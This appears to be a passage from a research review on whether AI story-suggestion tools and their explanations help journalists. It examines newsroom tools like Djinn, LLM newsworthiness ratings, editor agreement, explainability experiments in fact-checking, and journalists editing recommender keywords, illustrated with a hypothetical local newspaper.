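Other results are just as hard to attribute. Djinn helped iTromsø produce six cover stories in one week, and the newspaper's subscriptions rose by 15% in a year. But the newspaper was also automating routine work and investing in data journalism, so the whole rise can't be credited to Djinn.

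The spread of Djinn is better evidence that journalists find it useful. Polaris Media, which owns iTromsø, can't impose tools on its newsrooms because each has full editorial independence, but 35 of them had Djinn by February 2024. This shows that editors wanted the tool, but not that they choose well among its suggestions or that explanations contributed to its success.

Two related projects extend the approach to other documents. Demokratibasen ("Democracy Base") helps journalists follow local politics, and WAN-IFRA's *Lars Adrian Giske* describes it as modelled on Djinn. In the University of Bergen's *Can artificial intelligence strengthen local democracy?*, the project's leader, Asbjørn Leirvåg, says that editorial teams have already found documents that led to important stories and that they now reach key issues earlier, though this is again a developer's assessment. In Sweden, Jönköping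 University's *AI service to strengthen investigative journalism* (2026) announces a research project to build a service that collects and structures public documents and assesses their newsworthiness. Because that service is still in development, its researchers could compare versions with and without rationales before reporters get used to either.

### What journalists ask for

Journalists' accounts of their work suggest that they want evidence about the story more than an explanation of the software. *DMINR* (2022) reports a study in UK newsrooms that used the critical incident technique, in which people describe particular episodes from their work in detail. This is a better guide to behaviour than asking which features they would like, although it still depends on memory. The journalists tended to gather material from several sources to see which facts recurred, which helped them confirm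 that the facts were accurate and gave them ideas. Among other requirements, the researchers concluded that a tool should let journalists view documents with background information, so that they can question what they find.

For paper 41, that would mean showing the methane readings with a link to page 52, next to the town's earlier survey of the landfill and any inspection reports. If two documents had the same reading, that would partly confirm it, unless one had copied the other. The reporter could not check a statement that the paper "scores highly for public impact" against other documents in this way.

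*Exploring Reporter-Desired Features for an AI-Generated Legislative News Tip Sheet* presents AI4Reporters, a prototype that produces tip sheets, or short briefings on possible stories. In a survey, reporters who cover legislatures valued alerts that they could customise to follow particular people, issues or legislative actions. In follow-up interviews, reporters raised concerns about transparency, trust and timeliness, and they differed on how far such a tool should influence their work.

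A customised alert comes with its own rationale. If a reporter in Eastmere has set an alert for landfills, "matches your alert for 'landfill'" is short, faithful and easy to understand. But a match shows only that the document contains something she was looking for, not that it is newsworthy, and she won't be alerted to dangers she never thought to include. A newsworthiness score could help most with those dangers, and she would also most need a reason for those suggestions, because she did not choose the criterion herself.

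For recommenders that place published articles, journalists may be asking more for influence over the system. Kareem and colleagues cite Alaqabawy and colleagues (2023), who interviewed journalists and argued that designers should treat them as first-class users of news recommenders, alongside other stakeholders. Explanations could support that role, but only if journalists can also change what the recommender does.

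Interviews and surveys can show what journalists want, but not whether getting it would improve their choices. Reporters may ask for background and then ignore it when they are busy, or become more confident in a bad lead because it comes with several links. The extended trial by Diakopoulos and colleagues comes closer to real work because the journalists used a lead-finding tool, but its findings concern the practices that such a tool makes possible or changes. To measure the benefit of an explanation, researchers would also need to compare explained suggestions with the same suggestions unexplained, and have some standard for which leads were worth pursuing.

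More information also takes longer to read, which a wish list leaves out. Suppose a reporter has ten minutes a day for suggestions, as in the Online News Association's account of Djinn. If a title and a one-sentence rationale take her 15 seconds, she can consider 40 documents. If quoted passages, earlier stories and background raise that to a minute, she can consider ten. She will understand those ten much better, but if the landfill paper ranks fourteenth that day, she won't get to it.

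## How often are the suggestions right, and who decides?

To measure calibrated reliance, researchers must first decide which suggestions were right, but suggestions about newsworthiness can only partly be checked against facts. Anyone can check in the annex to paper 41 that methane exceeded the limit in two of five wells. Whether that deserves the front page, a paragraph or nothing is a judgement that depends on the newspaper, its readers and what else happened that week.

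Researchers therefore need a substitute for the right answer. Hagar and colleagues used people's ratings. In 2023, Spangher and colleagues used past coverage, while *Modeling "Newsworthiness" for Lead-Generation Across Corpora* used placement on the front page. If the Eastmere newspaper ran the methane story on page 5, paper 41 would count as newsworthy by the coverage standard but less newsworthy by the front-page standard.

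Past coverage is a harsh standard for a list of ten. The *Chronicle* usually covered at most three proposals per meeting, so at least seven of the ten would usually count as wrong even if the ranking were perfect. Some of those seven might be stories the paper had no room for or its reporters never noticed. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that past coverage predicts future coverage and that journalists generally agree.

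### How far do people agree?

Hagar and colleagues' ratings cast doubt on that agreement. Three of the researchers extracted 75 uses of generative AI in newsrooms from 20 trade-press articles about AI in journalism and rated how newsworthy each was from 1 to 5. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only between 0.034 and 0.290. Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

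Suppose two Eastmere editors each mark 30 of 100 council papers as newsworthy and give the same verdict on 66. Only 13 papers would be on both lists. The editors would agree on about 58 papers by chance, mostly because both reject most papers. Kappa is the eight agreements beyond chance divided by the 42 that were possible, or 0.19.

The kappas may understate how closely the three raters agreed. In its basic form, kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 5. Hagar and colleagues do not report how often the raters came within one point of each other.

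Still, people disagree even about plainer questions. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for News Values Analysis*, Cheema, Azimi and colleagues had two people label 20 news articles for sentiment, timeliness, geographical proximity and the presence of influential people or organisations. The average kappa was 0.41, with a range of 0.13 to 0.76. Both annotators had a background in computer science, so journalists might have agreed more. But the two had written guidelines and only had to identify the news values, not decide how much they mattered.

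### Finding leads is easier than rating them

Hagar and colleagues gave the same 20 articles to five OpenAI models. The o3 model was the best at finding the use cases, with 72 of the 75, a recall of 96%. It also listed seven that the annotators had not, so 72 of its 79 items were right, a precision of 91%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was 0.94.

Rating the use cases by the prompt's four news values went much worse. o3 matched the humans' average rating 44% of the time and came within one point 86% of the time. Coming within one point is fairly easy on a five-point scale, because a model that always answered 3 would do so whenever the human rating was 2, 3 or 4.

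All five models rated the items higher on average than the humans did, so an editor who reads "newsworthiness 4" literally will often expect too much. Hagar and colleagues report an R² of −1.24 for o3, which means its squared errors were more than twice as large as if it had given every item the humans' average score.

This kind of error need not change a ranking, because adding a point to every score leaves the order the same. The correlation between o3's ratings and the humans' was 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, so the scores carried some information about which items were better. The correlation may overstate o3's performance, since Hagar and colleagues had refined the prompt on articles from the same collection as the test sample.

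Newer models have since replaced all five, but a newsroom can't assume that they do better. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, still missed 15 use cases and listed 24 that the annotators had not. Vincent (2026), in *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations*, warns that newer models could be more or less accurate on the simpler task of identifying the sources in a news story. Research has also moved on to autonomous AI agents, which *Robo-Reporters* (2026) evaluates as gatekeepers.

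### A week with one reporter

Hagar and colleagues then ran the pipeline with o3 for a week. It processed 89 articles and extracted 274 use cases, and a reporter who covers the subject assessed a random sample of 20. The reporter was a co-author of the paper, so the assessment was not independent.

The model and the reporter gave the same rating in 26.7% of cases and came within one point in 46.7%. That is four and seven items out of 15, so some of the 20 apparently had no usable pair of ratings. With so few items, a single one would move either figure by almost seven points. Both figures are well below the 44% and 86% from the earlier test, perhaps partly because one person's ratings are more erratic than the average of three. The model's average was slightly below the reporter's this time (3.27 against 3.47), so a newsroom could not correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

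An editor may care more about whether o3's high scores identify good leads. Of the items that o3 rated 4 or above, the reporter also rated half 4 or above (a precision of 0.50). Of the items that the reporter rated 4 or above, o3 also rated half that high (a recall of 0.50).

Three items in the sample got high ratings from both and were new to the reporter. Scaled up to all 274 items, that would be about 40 leads in a week, but an estimate from three cases is very uncertain, and some of the 40 would be duplicates. A run took about 12 minutes and cost roughly 15 cents, so the tool could be worth having even if half of its high ratings were wrong, provided the reporter could reject the bad ones quickly.

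### What San Francisco's numbers mean

The older San Francisco study produced a more impressive figure. Spangher and colleagues showed lists of ten proposals from each meeting to two journalists with more than 40 years of newsroom experience between them. The journalists preferred the model's lists to random ones 84% of the time.

The model's top ten included 64% of the proposals the *Chronicle* went on to cover. Ten picked at random from a meeting of 55 would include about 18%, though random selection is easy to beat. The model's list still missed more than a third of the covered proposals. The model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

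The same journalists also tried to pick out the covered proposals from a set in which one in three had received coverage. Their F1 was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the model, and their kappa was 0.36. Neither journalist worked in San Francisco, so the results show how well experienced outsiders can guess the *Chronicle*'s choices, but not whether those choices were good.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked how much of such choices can be put into words. Their journalism data included which press releases news outlets covered and which articles appeared on homepages. They trained one model on the full texts and another only on scores for criteria that could be written down, such as a question for a language model or a check for a program. In journalism, the written criteria accounted for at least 85% of the full model's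 predictive power above chance. For example, if the full model ranked a covered press release above an uncovered one 70% of the time, where chance is 50%, the model using written criteria would do so at least 67% of the time.

This is encouraging for rationales, because it suggests that most reasons behind news choices could each be stated in a sentence. But the researchers found their criteria by running several search methods over large sets of past decisions, and a prompt with four news values may capture much less. They also measured only shared preferences and treated each editor's own taste as noise. The written criteria missed some items, such as a press release titled "Target Addresses Firearms in Stores", which scored high with the full model and low on the criteria.

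### Three kinds of error

A suggestion can be wrong in three ways, and a different person or document settles each one.

| Error | Invented example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement about the document | "Methane exceeded the limit in four wells" | The annex, which lists two |
| A poor judgement of importance | A routine change to parking permits scores 5 | Journalists who know the subject |
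| A mismatch with the outlet's priorities | A sound lead about a national rail contract, sent to a paper that covers only Eastmere | The outlet's own editors |

Rationales are best at exposing false statements, as long as the rationale is specific. An editor can check "four wells" against page 52 in seconds, but "raises safety concerns" is too vague to check. The mistake may also be only in the rationale, and she could then reject a good suggestion because of it.

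A rationale with little detail can show that a tool has overrated a lead. When o3 rated a use case higher than the reporter did, the cause was consistently a lack of detail. For example, "AI-driven investigative tools" might have become interesting with more reporting but included nothing specific to report on. If a rationale is no more specific than that, an editor can see that there is no story yet. But a language model may fill the gap with fluent generalities. The pipeline's notes on strengths, challenges and newsroom impact often lacked what the reporter needed, such as named sources and the scope and timing of a deployment.

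Underrated items are harder to catch than overrated ones, because an editor would see the rationale for one only if it still made the list. The model gave too little weight to practical impact compared with technical novelty.

Mismatches are common because outlets want different things. *Rewrite the News* (2026) describes how journalists at the Slovenian news agency STA publish only a small part of the foreign news they receive, choosing what seems relevant to Slovenia and their subscribers. A general-purpose model doesn't apply such criteria unless someone supplies them. Before any training on the *Chronicle*'s coverage, GPT-4 often recognised proposals in the national news, such as responses to COVID-19, but missed local ones such as a scooter ban and the renaming of a street. Kang, Vos and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o is more likely to reflect the perspectives of some groups of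 journalists than others, but they don't claim that this applies directly to its use in newsrooms.

A rationale can reveal a mismatch if it names the criterion. "Could affect rail fares nationwide" shows Eastmere's editor at once why the lead is not for her. "High public impact" doesn't, because it doesn't specify which public is affected.

Four of the 20 sampled use cases were duplicates, because the pipeline processed each article separately and several covered the same project. A duplicate can be accurate and important but still useless, since the newsroom already has it. Duplicates are closest to mismatches, but a rationale about one item can't expose them, and two differently worded rationales could even make one lead look like two. Software that compares the items would catch more duplicates than rationales would. The prompt also told the model to consider whether a use case was new,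 but the model had only the article, with no record of what the reporter already knew.

### What low agreement does to "over-reliance"

If journalists can't agree on what is newsworthy, it is hard to tell when one of them has relied on a tool too much. Suppose a tool suggests exactly the 30 papers that the first Eastmere editor would choose, and the second editor accepts them all. She has made no mistakes by his standard, but by her own she has accepted 17 bad suggestions. If rationales persuaded her, they may have improved her judgement or merely replaced it with his. A researcher who treats either editor's list as the truth has already assumed an answer to that question.

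Newsrooms don't always have a settled view for a tool to match. *Are Conversational AI Agents the Way Out?* (2026) reports that journalists sometimes have to argue strongly for a topic before editors approve it. A rationale could help in that argument even if the journalist and editor never agree on a score.

Some errors are clear even when agreement about importance is low. Both Eastmere editors would accept that the annex lists two wells rather than four, and that a lead already on the list doesn't need to be there twice. People also agree more when the choice is easier. The two journalists in the San Francisco study had a kappa of 0.36 when they picked out single proposals, but 0.60 when they compared the model's lists with random ones.

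Some disagreement also shrinks with practice. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), two people coded how news articles framed health issues. Their agreement scores for the seven frames ranged from 0.39 to 0.74 in the first round and from 0.71 to 0.94 in the second. Choosing a frame differs from judging newsworthiness, but both require interpretation. More detailed rules may not help. In their 2026 paper, Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same code to identical conditions. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

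So when editors accept a false statement or a duplicate, a newsroom can count it as over-reliance. For importance, it can only count departures from the judgement of people it has chosen. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes one way to do this for the broader question of how well AI models handle news. Its standards come from professionals in journalism, intelligence analysis, foreign policy, law, economics and academia, with a bipartisan advisory board. Such a panel may be credible to the general public, but it has no special authority over what a local paper in Eastmere should cover.

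The newsroom's own editors decide whether a suggestion is right, and they will sometimes disagree. If three of them judge each suggestion and the majority decides, a 2–1 vote produces the same label as a 3–0 vote. An editor who accepts a suggestion that her colleagues rejected 2–1 agrees with one of them, but if the newsroom keeps only the label, her choice will look the same as accepting a suggestion that all three recognized as wrong.

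## Do explanations change journalists' trust and the accuracy of their decisions?

Explanations seem to raise journalists' trust in an AI system, but nobody has shown that they make journalists' decisions more or less accurate. Both conclusions are based mostly on one experiment, in which 27 journalists checked facts rather than chose stories.

### Eight news items and a simulated AI

Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to judge how truthful eight news items were. The journalists came from media outlets that work with the research institute. The items covered the environment, crime and gender, and came from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact.

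Participants rated each item, then saw a rating presented as an AI system's and could revise their own. The researchers, not an AI, had set these ratings, which let them choose where the errors would be. Six ratings were correct, but one labeled a true item fake and another labeled a fake item true. The researchers picked clear-cut stories for these two so that participants would have a fair chance of noticing the mistakes.

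Each participant used one of three versions:

- no explanation, only the item, its source and date, and the AI's rating
- highlights in the text, yellow for passages that bore on its truthfulness and cyan for emotional language, plus a readability rating
- a short free-text explanation of the AI's rating, which is the closest of the three to a rationale

The AI's accuracy was 0.75, or six items out of eight. The participants' accuracy was as follows.

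| | Before seeing the AI's rating | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The crowdworkers improved significantly and ended up more accurate than the AI, so they can't simply have copied it. The journalists were already much more accurate than the AI and barely improved. If accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, the journalists gained about two correct verdicts out of 216.

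That comparison pools all three versions, so it shows the effect of seeing the AI's rating, not the effect of an explanation. It may also have missed a small but consistent change, because it uses a test meant for separate groups although the same people gave both ratings. Measuring the effect of explanations requires comparing the versions. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that which version journalists saw made no difference to their accuracy, while free text helped crowdworkers most.

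They also compared journalists with crowdworkers in each version. The journalists were significantly more accurate than the crowdworkers with highlights, but not with free text. The researchers take this to mean that free text brought laypeople close to expert level. That may be true, but only ten journalists saw the free text, and a test with so few people can easily miss a real difference.

The journalists' nearly flat average may also hide two opposite changes. In an appendix, Schmitt and colleagues report that accuracy rose on the correctly labelled items after people saw the AI's rating and fell on the mislabelled ones, for journalists as well as crowdworkers. Suppose journalists gained three percentage points on each of the six correct items and lost five on each of the two wrong ones. Their average would rise by one point:

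(6 × 3 − 2 × 5) / 8 = 1

An AI that was wrong more often would then have made the same journalists worse.

### What the trust questionnaires measured

After each item, participants rated the AI on a seven-point scale. Journalists who saw explanations reported more trust than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant. At the end, all participants filled in a longer questionnaire about the system as a whole, and on this measure both kinds of explanation significantly raised journalists' trust. Neither kind did significantly better than the other.

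The two results may differ because they came from different questionnaires. The final one had 16 questions and statements under the heading of trust, but six of them were about understanding the system or the quality of its explanations, such as how satisfied participants were with the dashboard's "explanatory quality". People who have just seen explanations will tend to score higher on these six even if they are no more willing to believe the AI. Only the last two statements were directly about a tendency to trust it. The rise in the overall score is therefore weaker evidence of greater trust than it seems.

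Ratings of usefulness have a similar problem. Journalists who saw highlights or free text rated the system's explanations as significantly more useful than those who saw neither. But the group without explanations had to answer the same questions, including one on how useful the "explainability features" were, so its lower ratings are hardly surprising.

Journalists trusted the AI significantly less than crowdworkers did when it gave no explanation and when it used highlights. With free-text explanations, the difference was not significant. The AI was wrong about one item in four and the journalists were better at the task, so greater acceptance of its suggestions would not necessarily help a newsroom.

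### Did journalists follow the wrong ratings?

Journalists followed the AI's two wrong ratings much less than crowdworkers did. Schmitt and colleagues scored how far each person moved towards the AI's rating, from 0 to 1. If a journalist first rates an item as 80% truthful, the AI says 20%, and she changes her rating to 50%, she has moved halfway and scores 0.5. Both groups scored significantly lower on the two items the AI rated wrongly than on the others, as they should if their reliance is calibrated.

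However, the score favours people whose first judgement is good. A journalist who starts at 78% when the AI's estimate is 80% needs to move only two points to score 1. On a mislabelled item, a journalist with the same good judgement starts far from the AI's estimate and would have to move perhaps 60 points to get the same score. Some of the journalists' apparent resistance to wrong answers may therefore only reflect how far away they started. Their accuracy on these items also fell, so some of them did move towards the wrong answer.

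Designers of rationales need to know whether explanations made journalists more likely to follow a wrong rating. The published comparison doesn't show this, because it separates the items by type but not by version. Even a breakdown by version would be hard to interpret, because eight to ten journalists judging two mislabelled items gives only 16 to 20 judgements per version. Schmitt and colleagues write that free text led to over-reliance, "especially when crowdworkers use it", but the journalists' reported scores don't establish that it had this effect on them.

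The type of free-text explanation could matter too. An explanation that argues for the AI's verdict gives the reader no reason to doubt it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) compares such explanations with ones that describe why the system is uncertain. Its researchers expected the explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance.

The study's measure of expertise doesn't explain why journalists resisted better than crowdworkers. Schmitt and colleagues write that journalists had significantly higher media literacy, but in their table the journalists average 5.67 out of 7 and the crowdworkers 5.73. Participants rated themselves on statements such as "I can identify misinformation in news", so the scale may reflect self-confidence as much as skill. Journalists with high scores did lose less accuracy on the mislabelled items, but there were only 27 journalists, split across three levels of literacy,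 so each group was very small.

### How large an effect could the study have found?

According to the text of the paper, eight journalists saw no explanation, nine saw highlights and ten saw free text. Suppose a researcher compares the eight with the ten and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance. As an approximation, the difference must be at least:

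(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/8 + 1/10) ≈ 1.33 standard deviations

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance. By a common convention, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is already large.

To turn this into accuracy, suppose each journalist has an 88% chance of being right about each of the eight items. Luck alone would then spread their individual results with a standard deviation of:

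√(0.88 × 0.12 / 8) ≈ 0.115

The smallest difference the study could reliably detect is about 0.15 (1.33 × 0.115), but journalists who start at 0.88 can improve by at most 0.12. If free text had raised their accuracy to 0.95, it would have prevented more than half of their mistakes, and the study would have missed the improvement about two times in three. It would also usually have missed a fall to 0.80. Under the same assumptions, a researcher would need about 200 journalists in each version to detect a rise of three percentage points.

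(An appendix table gives the group sizes as 10, 7 and 10 instead. With ten in each of the two groups, the minimum would be 1.25 standard deviations, which changes little.)

The groups were so small that only very large differences could reach statistical significance. The lack of a significant effect on journalists' accuracy therefore rules out only a very large effect. The small groups also weaken the significant results, such as the rise in overall trust, because differences that reach significance in small samples are often overestimates.

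### From fact-checking to choosing stories

The explanations in the experiment were better than a newsroom tool could reliably produce. People wrote them, partly from the introductory summaries on fact-checking websites, and Schmitt and colleagues describe them as an idealised version of what software might produce one day. They could include facts from outside the article, so crowdworkers got a fact-checker's research as well as a reason for the AI's rating, which may be why free text helped so much. In Eastmere, the equivalent would be a rationale that told the editor about the vents even though paper 41 never mentioned them.

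No model produced the ratings, so the explanations could be plausible but couldn't be faithful to a model's reasoning. The experiment can't show what happens when journalists learn a system's real reasons, or when a language model invents some.

Participants also read each item and formed an opinion before they saw the AI's rating, which gave them something to compare it with. A recommender that finds leads makes its suggestion before the journalist has read the item. Eastmere's editor, for example, has no opinion about paper 41 until the software puts it on her list. The experiment also couldn't test the effect of omissions, because participants saw every item.

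The journalists also achieved their high accuracy on a task with checkable answers. Questions of newsworthiness often have no such answers, as the low agreement among Hagar and colleagues' raters suggests. A rationale can more easily change journalists' minds when they are less sure of their own judgement, which may make their decisions better or worse.

Finally, journalists without the AI in the experiment still read all eight items, and did better than the AI. But a reporter without a recommender can't read all 58 council papers, so even a tool with worse judgement than hers could be useful.

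### A second paper about the same people

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) also reports a study of explanations in fact-checking, but it is almost certainly the same experiment as the first rather than further evidence for it. In their abstract, Schmitt and colleagues describe 406 participants, including crowdworkers and journalists, and warn that explanations can lead to overconfidence.

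Both papers report 600 participants and 167 exclusions, which leaves 433, the total of the first paper's 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. Several test results are also identical, including a value of 7470 in the test showing that people understood the system better with highlights than with no explanation. Two separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce the same numbers. The later paper's 406 participants therefore appear to be the crowdworkers alone, although its abstract suggests otherwise and it includes a chart of the journalists' accuracy. The later paper cites the first but doesn't disclose that it reuses the data.

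The later paper's warning about overconfidence has little support, because the study did not measure how confident participants were in their own judgements. The warning may refer to over-reliance, which the paper discusses elsewhere, but a person can follow a wrong suggestion while feeling unsure.

The second paper interprets the accuracy results differently. Both journalists and crowdworkers had a higher median accuracy with free-text explanations, but their results also varied more, which the paper attributes to explanations leaving more room for individual interpretation. With about ten journalists in that group, one or two poor performances could have produced the wider spread. The higher median is also too uncertain to overturn the first paper's conclusion that free text made no difference to experts.

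The later paper's most useful addition is its analysis of what participants asked for. Of those who saw no explanation, 20.3% wanted to know more about how the AI reached its score, compared with 10.0% of those who saw highlights and 8.3% of those who saw free-text explanations. Explanations apparently met some of this demand, though about four in five people who saw none didn't ask for this information. The most common request was for information about the article's source, such as the publisher's name and a link to the original. The participants were mostly or entirely crowdworkers, but the journalists in the *DMINR* study also wanted material they could check for themselves.

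### Journalists with other tools

Two more studies are relevant to this question but don't test it directly. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes role-playing sessions in which 24 US journalists had to decide whether videos in invented breaking-news stories were authentic. They could use DeFake, a detection tool the researchers built for journalists. They usually began with traditional methods, such as contacting sources they knew, and turned to the tool when they got stuck or ran short of time.

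A few journalists relied on the tool too much, especially when its result matched their first impression. Schmitt's experiment was poorly suited to detecting this because its two mislabelled items were clear-cut, so most journalists' first impression probably contradicted the AI and made them more cautious. An editor who already suspects that the old landfill is leaking would be more at risk, because a rationale about methane would confirm her belief and she might not open page 52. The account doesn't mention whether versions with and without explanations were compared, so it can't show whether an explanation would have made these journalists more or less careful.

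The other study is closer to story selection. In *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2024) built a prototype that helps fact-checkers decide which claims to investigate, and 16 professionals tried it. The prototype ranked tweets about COVID-19 by four criteria: whether a claim could be verified, was likely to be false, was likely to do harm, and would interest the public. Users could adjust the weight of each criterion with a slider and see the ranking change. They could also describe their own criterion for a language model to apply. For comparison, the researchers built a version that ranked claims by a single score.

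The sliders partly explain the ranking. A fact-checker who has set "likely harmful" to the maximum knows roughly why the top claim is there. She doesn't know why the software rated that claim harmful, and the models behind the four criteria were right only about 70 to 75% of the time. The professionals prioritised claims in a hierarchy they hadn't spelled out for themselves, so a rationale that lists four scores side by side may not match how they choose.

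Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier report in which fact-checkers complained about a ranking tool from Meta. They knew the tool used user reports and popularity measures but not how it combined them, which made the ranking hard to trust. This is some evidence that professionals who select material want to know why it is ranked as it is. But Liu and colleagues designed their sessions to learn what fact-checkers need, not to show that the prototype worked, and the prototype showed sliders rather than written reasons.

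A brief search of preprints and the web in October 2026, using three queries, found no experiment that gave working journalists the same story suggestions with and without rationales. The search could easily have missed one, particularly if a newsroom ran it privately. But *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026) leaves a closely related question to future work, namely what local journalists need from an AI's written reasoning. It also cites evidence that journalists may be reluctant to reject AI output.

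## Can journalists use explanations to improve the recommender?

There is little evidence that journalists can improve a recommender by correcting what its explanations show. In an experiment with 25 journalists, the systems whose keywords they could edit made worse predictions than the others. In another experiment, people with no special training improved a program by editing its words, but they had an easier task and better tools.

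### Overruling and adjusting

When Eastmere's editor overrules a suggestion, the tool will still rank a similar paper just as high next month unless somebody adjusts it.

Some tools learn from every rejection, but a rejection doesn't include the reason for it. If a journalist turns down a paper on landfills because a colleague is already working on the story, the tool may recommend fewer papers about landfills. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, describe the same problem with email. An engineer files a message from her colleague Bob about hockey under "sports", and can only hope that the software learns from the topic rather than the sender.

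An explanation could help a journalist correct the recommender by showing which feature to adjust, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it names the feature that actually produced the score. If the rationale cites methane but the word "school" produced the score, giving methane less weight won't fix the mistake and may cause the recommender to rank a real pollution story too low later.

### What happened when journalists edited keywords

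The 25 journalists, all professionals working in Germany, each trained a personal news classifier, a program that predicts whether its user will find a story interesting. They rated six blocks of 12 stories from the public broadcaster ARD and the magazine *Der Spiegel*. After each block, the software trained a new model and showed them three explanations:

- headlines sorted by what the model had predicted and whether it was right
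- the model's accuracy, precision and recall
- the 15 most influential keywords, each marked as weak, medium or strong

About half of the journalists could also change how much each keyword counted. At the end, all the journalists rated how much the explanations helped, from 0 (very little) to 10 (very much).

| Average helpfulness | Could edit keywords | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted headlines | 4.67 | 3.54 |
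| Performance figures | 2.67 | 3.62 |
| Keywords | 3.50 | 3.85 |

No average reached the midpoint of 5, and the differences between explanations were small enough that they could have been due to chance. When asked how well they understood why the system included some stories and not others, 60% answered "not very well" or "not well at all".

This doesn't show that the explanations were useless, because every journalist saw all three and there was no control group. The researchers compared the answers with how well the same journalists thought they understood Facebook's News Feed. Of the 25 journalists, 15 gave one of the two negative answers about the recommender, just one more than the 14 (56%) who did so about News Feed. Facebook is also a poor substitute for a control group, since it is a different system that many of them had probably used for years.

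The results for editing are more worrying. Systems without edited keywords had 12.84% better accuracy, 15.17% higher recall and 22.44% better precision. Judging by the wording, these differences seem to be relative, so if precision was 50% with editing, it would be about 61% without. If the researchers meant percentage points, it would be about 72%. Among the edited systems, those whose users marked a few keywords as interesting did much better than those whose users marked many as uninteresting.

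The researchers suggest that the words journalists care about are not the words that matter in the model's scoring. The software may have made this worse by listing the words with the highest probability in interesting stories, since a word can be just as common in boring ones. In Eastmere, "council" would appear in nearly every paper the newspaper covered and nearly every paper it ignored. Its likelihood ratio would be close to 1, so it would hardly affect the score, but it could still top the list. An editor might reasonably mark it as uninteresting, and the software would then count it as evidence against almost every paper.

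The dissertation *Users & Machine Learning-based Curation Systems* (2020) describes a similar "explanatory gap" between the information available to explain such systems and what users need to understand them.

The experiment is still weak evidence of what editing would do in a newsroom. Different people trained the edited and unedited systems, so a few journalists with unpredictable tastes could account for some of the gap. Each model learned from only 10 to 60 stories. The models also used only the nouns in each story's teaser, so they couldn't distinguish "methane found" from "no methane found".

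The researchers also scored each system on how well it predicted its own user's interests. Suppose a journalist finds pension policy boring but turns up "pension" because she thinks the public needs to know about it. Her edit would lower the system's score even if it made the selection better by her newspaper's standards.

### A task where editing helped

Kulesza and colleagues asked 77 people with little or no programming experience to teach a program to sort hockey messages from baseball messages. The program started with five examples of each and 1,185 unsorted messages. For half an hour, 37 participants could only label messages, while the other 40 could also see which words the program used and add words, remove them or change their importance.

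The group that could edit words labelled 47 messages on average, compared with 182 for the group that only labelled, but ended up with the better program. Its F1 score was 0.85, compared with 0.77. The group that could edit words also understood the program better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how it worked, compared with 10.4.

However, those scores came from programs that used a short list of words. When the researchers let the programs use every word in the labelled messages, the group that had only labelled messages scored higher, 0.94 against 0.87. Editing words therefore seems most useful when there are few examples. A local newspaper that has covered three contaminated sites in ten years would have few examples of that topic. If it covers school budgets every year, its past decisions on those stories could teach the tool more than a list of words.

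It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed, because the same people who saw them could edit the words. One explanation mostly failed. The program based its prior odds on how many messages were already in each folder and showed this in a bar chart, but people who saw the chart averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about it. An editor using a newsroom tool could also overlook the prior odds, and adjust one keyword after another when the prior odds are why so many scores are too high.

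The hockey task was easier because every message had a right answer, and most people know some words that belong to one sport and not the other. Listing the words that make a story interesting is much harder.

The participants could also do more than the journalists. On average, they added 34.5 words and removed 7.4 of the program's original ten, whereas the journalists could only change the importance of words already on the list. Before adding a word, participants could see how many messages contained it. After each change, the program shaded the messages whose predicted topic had switched. Participants could also undo as many changes as they liked, which Kulesza and colleagues allowed because people's corrections can make a model worse.

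They also expect explanations to frustrate people who can see a mistake but can't correct it. They didn't test this, but it is a plausible risk for any newsroom tool that shows rationales but only lets journalists accept or reject suggestions.

### Four ways to adjust a recommender

A newsroom can adjust its recommender by changing weights, labelling examples, writing editorial rules or editing the prompt.

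| Method | Example in Eastmere | Where it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Make "methane" count for more | New topics with few past examples | The word means something else in other documents |
| Labelled examples | Mark 200 old papers as worth covering or not | Judgements that are hard to put into words | The tool learns the wrong lesson from a label |
| Editorial rules | Always list papers about contaminated land | Requirements that allow no exceptions | Routine papers also match the rule |
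| Prompt edits | "Give less weight to parking permits" | Criteria that take a sentence to explain | The model ignores the instruction or does the opposite |

Journalists have combined the first two. *Automating the News* (Diakopoulos, 2019) describes reporters searching about 100,000 documents for cases of sexual misconduct. One of them, Ernsthausen, read documents and noted terms that pointed towards or away from misconduct. Single words could mislead, since "breast" might refer to a case of negligence over breast cancer. So he and his colleagues tagged hundreds of documents as interesting or not, and the model learned from the tags how much each term should count. It was right 84% of the time. If that rate held for the whole collection, the model would have misjudged about 16,000 documents, but it gave the reporters a much smaller pile to start with.

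Weights can also be attached to features other than words. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) extract named features from a recommender that learns only from clicks and similar behaviour, and turn them into "knobs". In their example, an editor turns up a "David Lynch" knob to build recommendations around the director, even for people who have shown no interest in him. Spišák and colleagues note that editors' control over recommenders has been studied less than users' control. Existing methods usually boost single items or rearrange the results afterwards, so editors still depend on what the system has already ranked.

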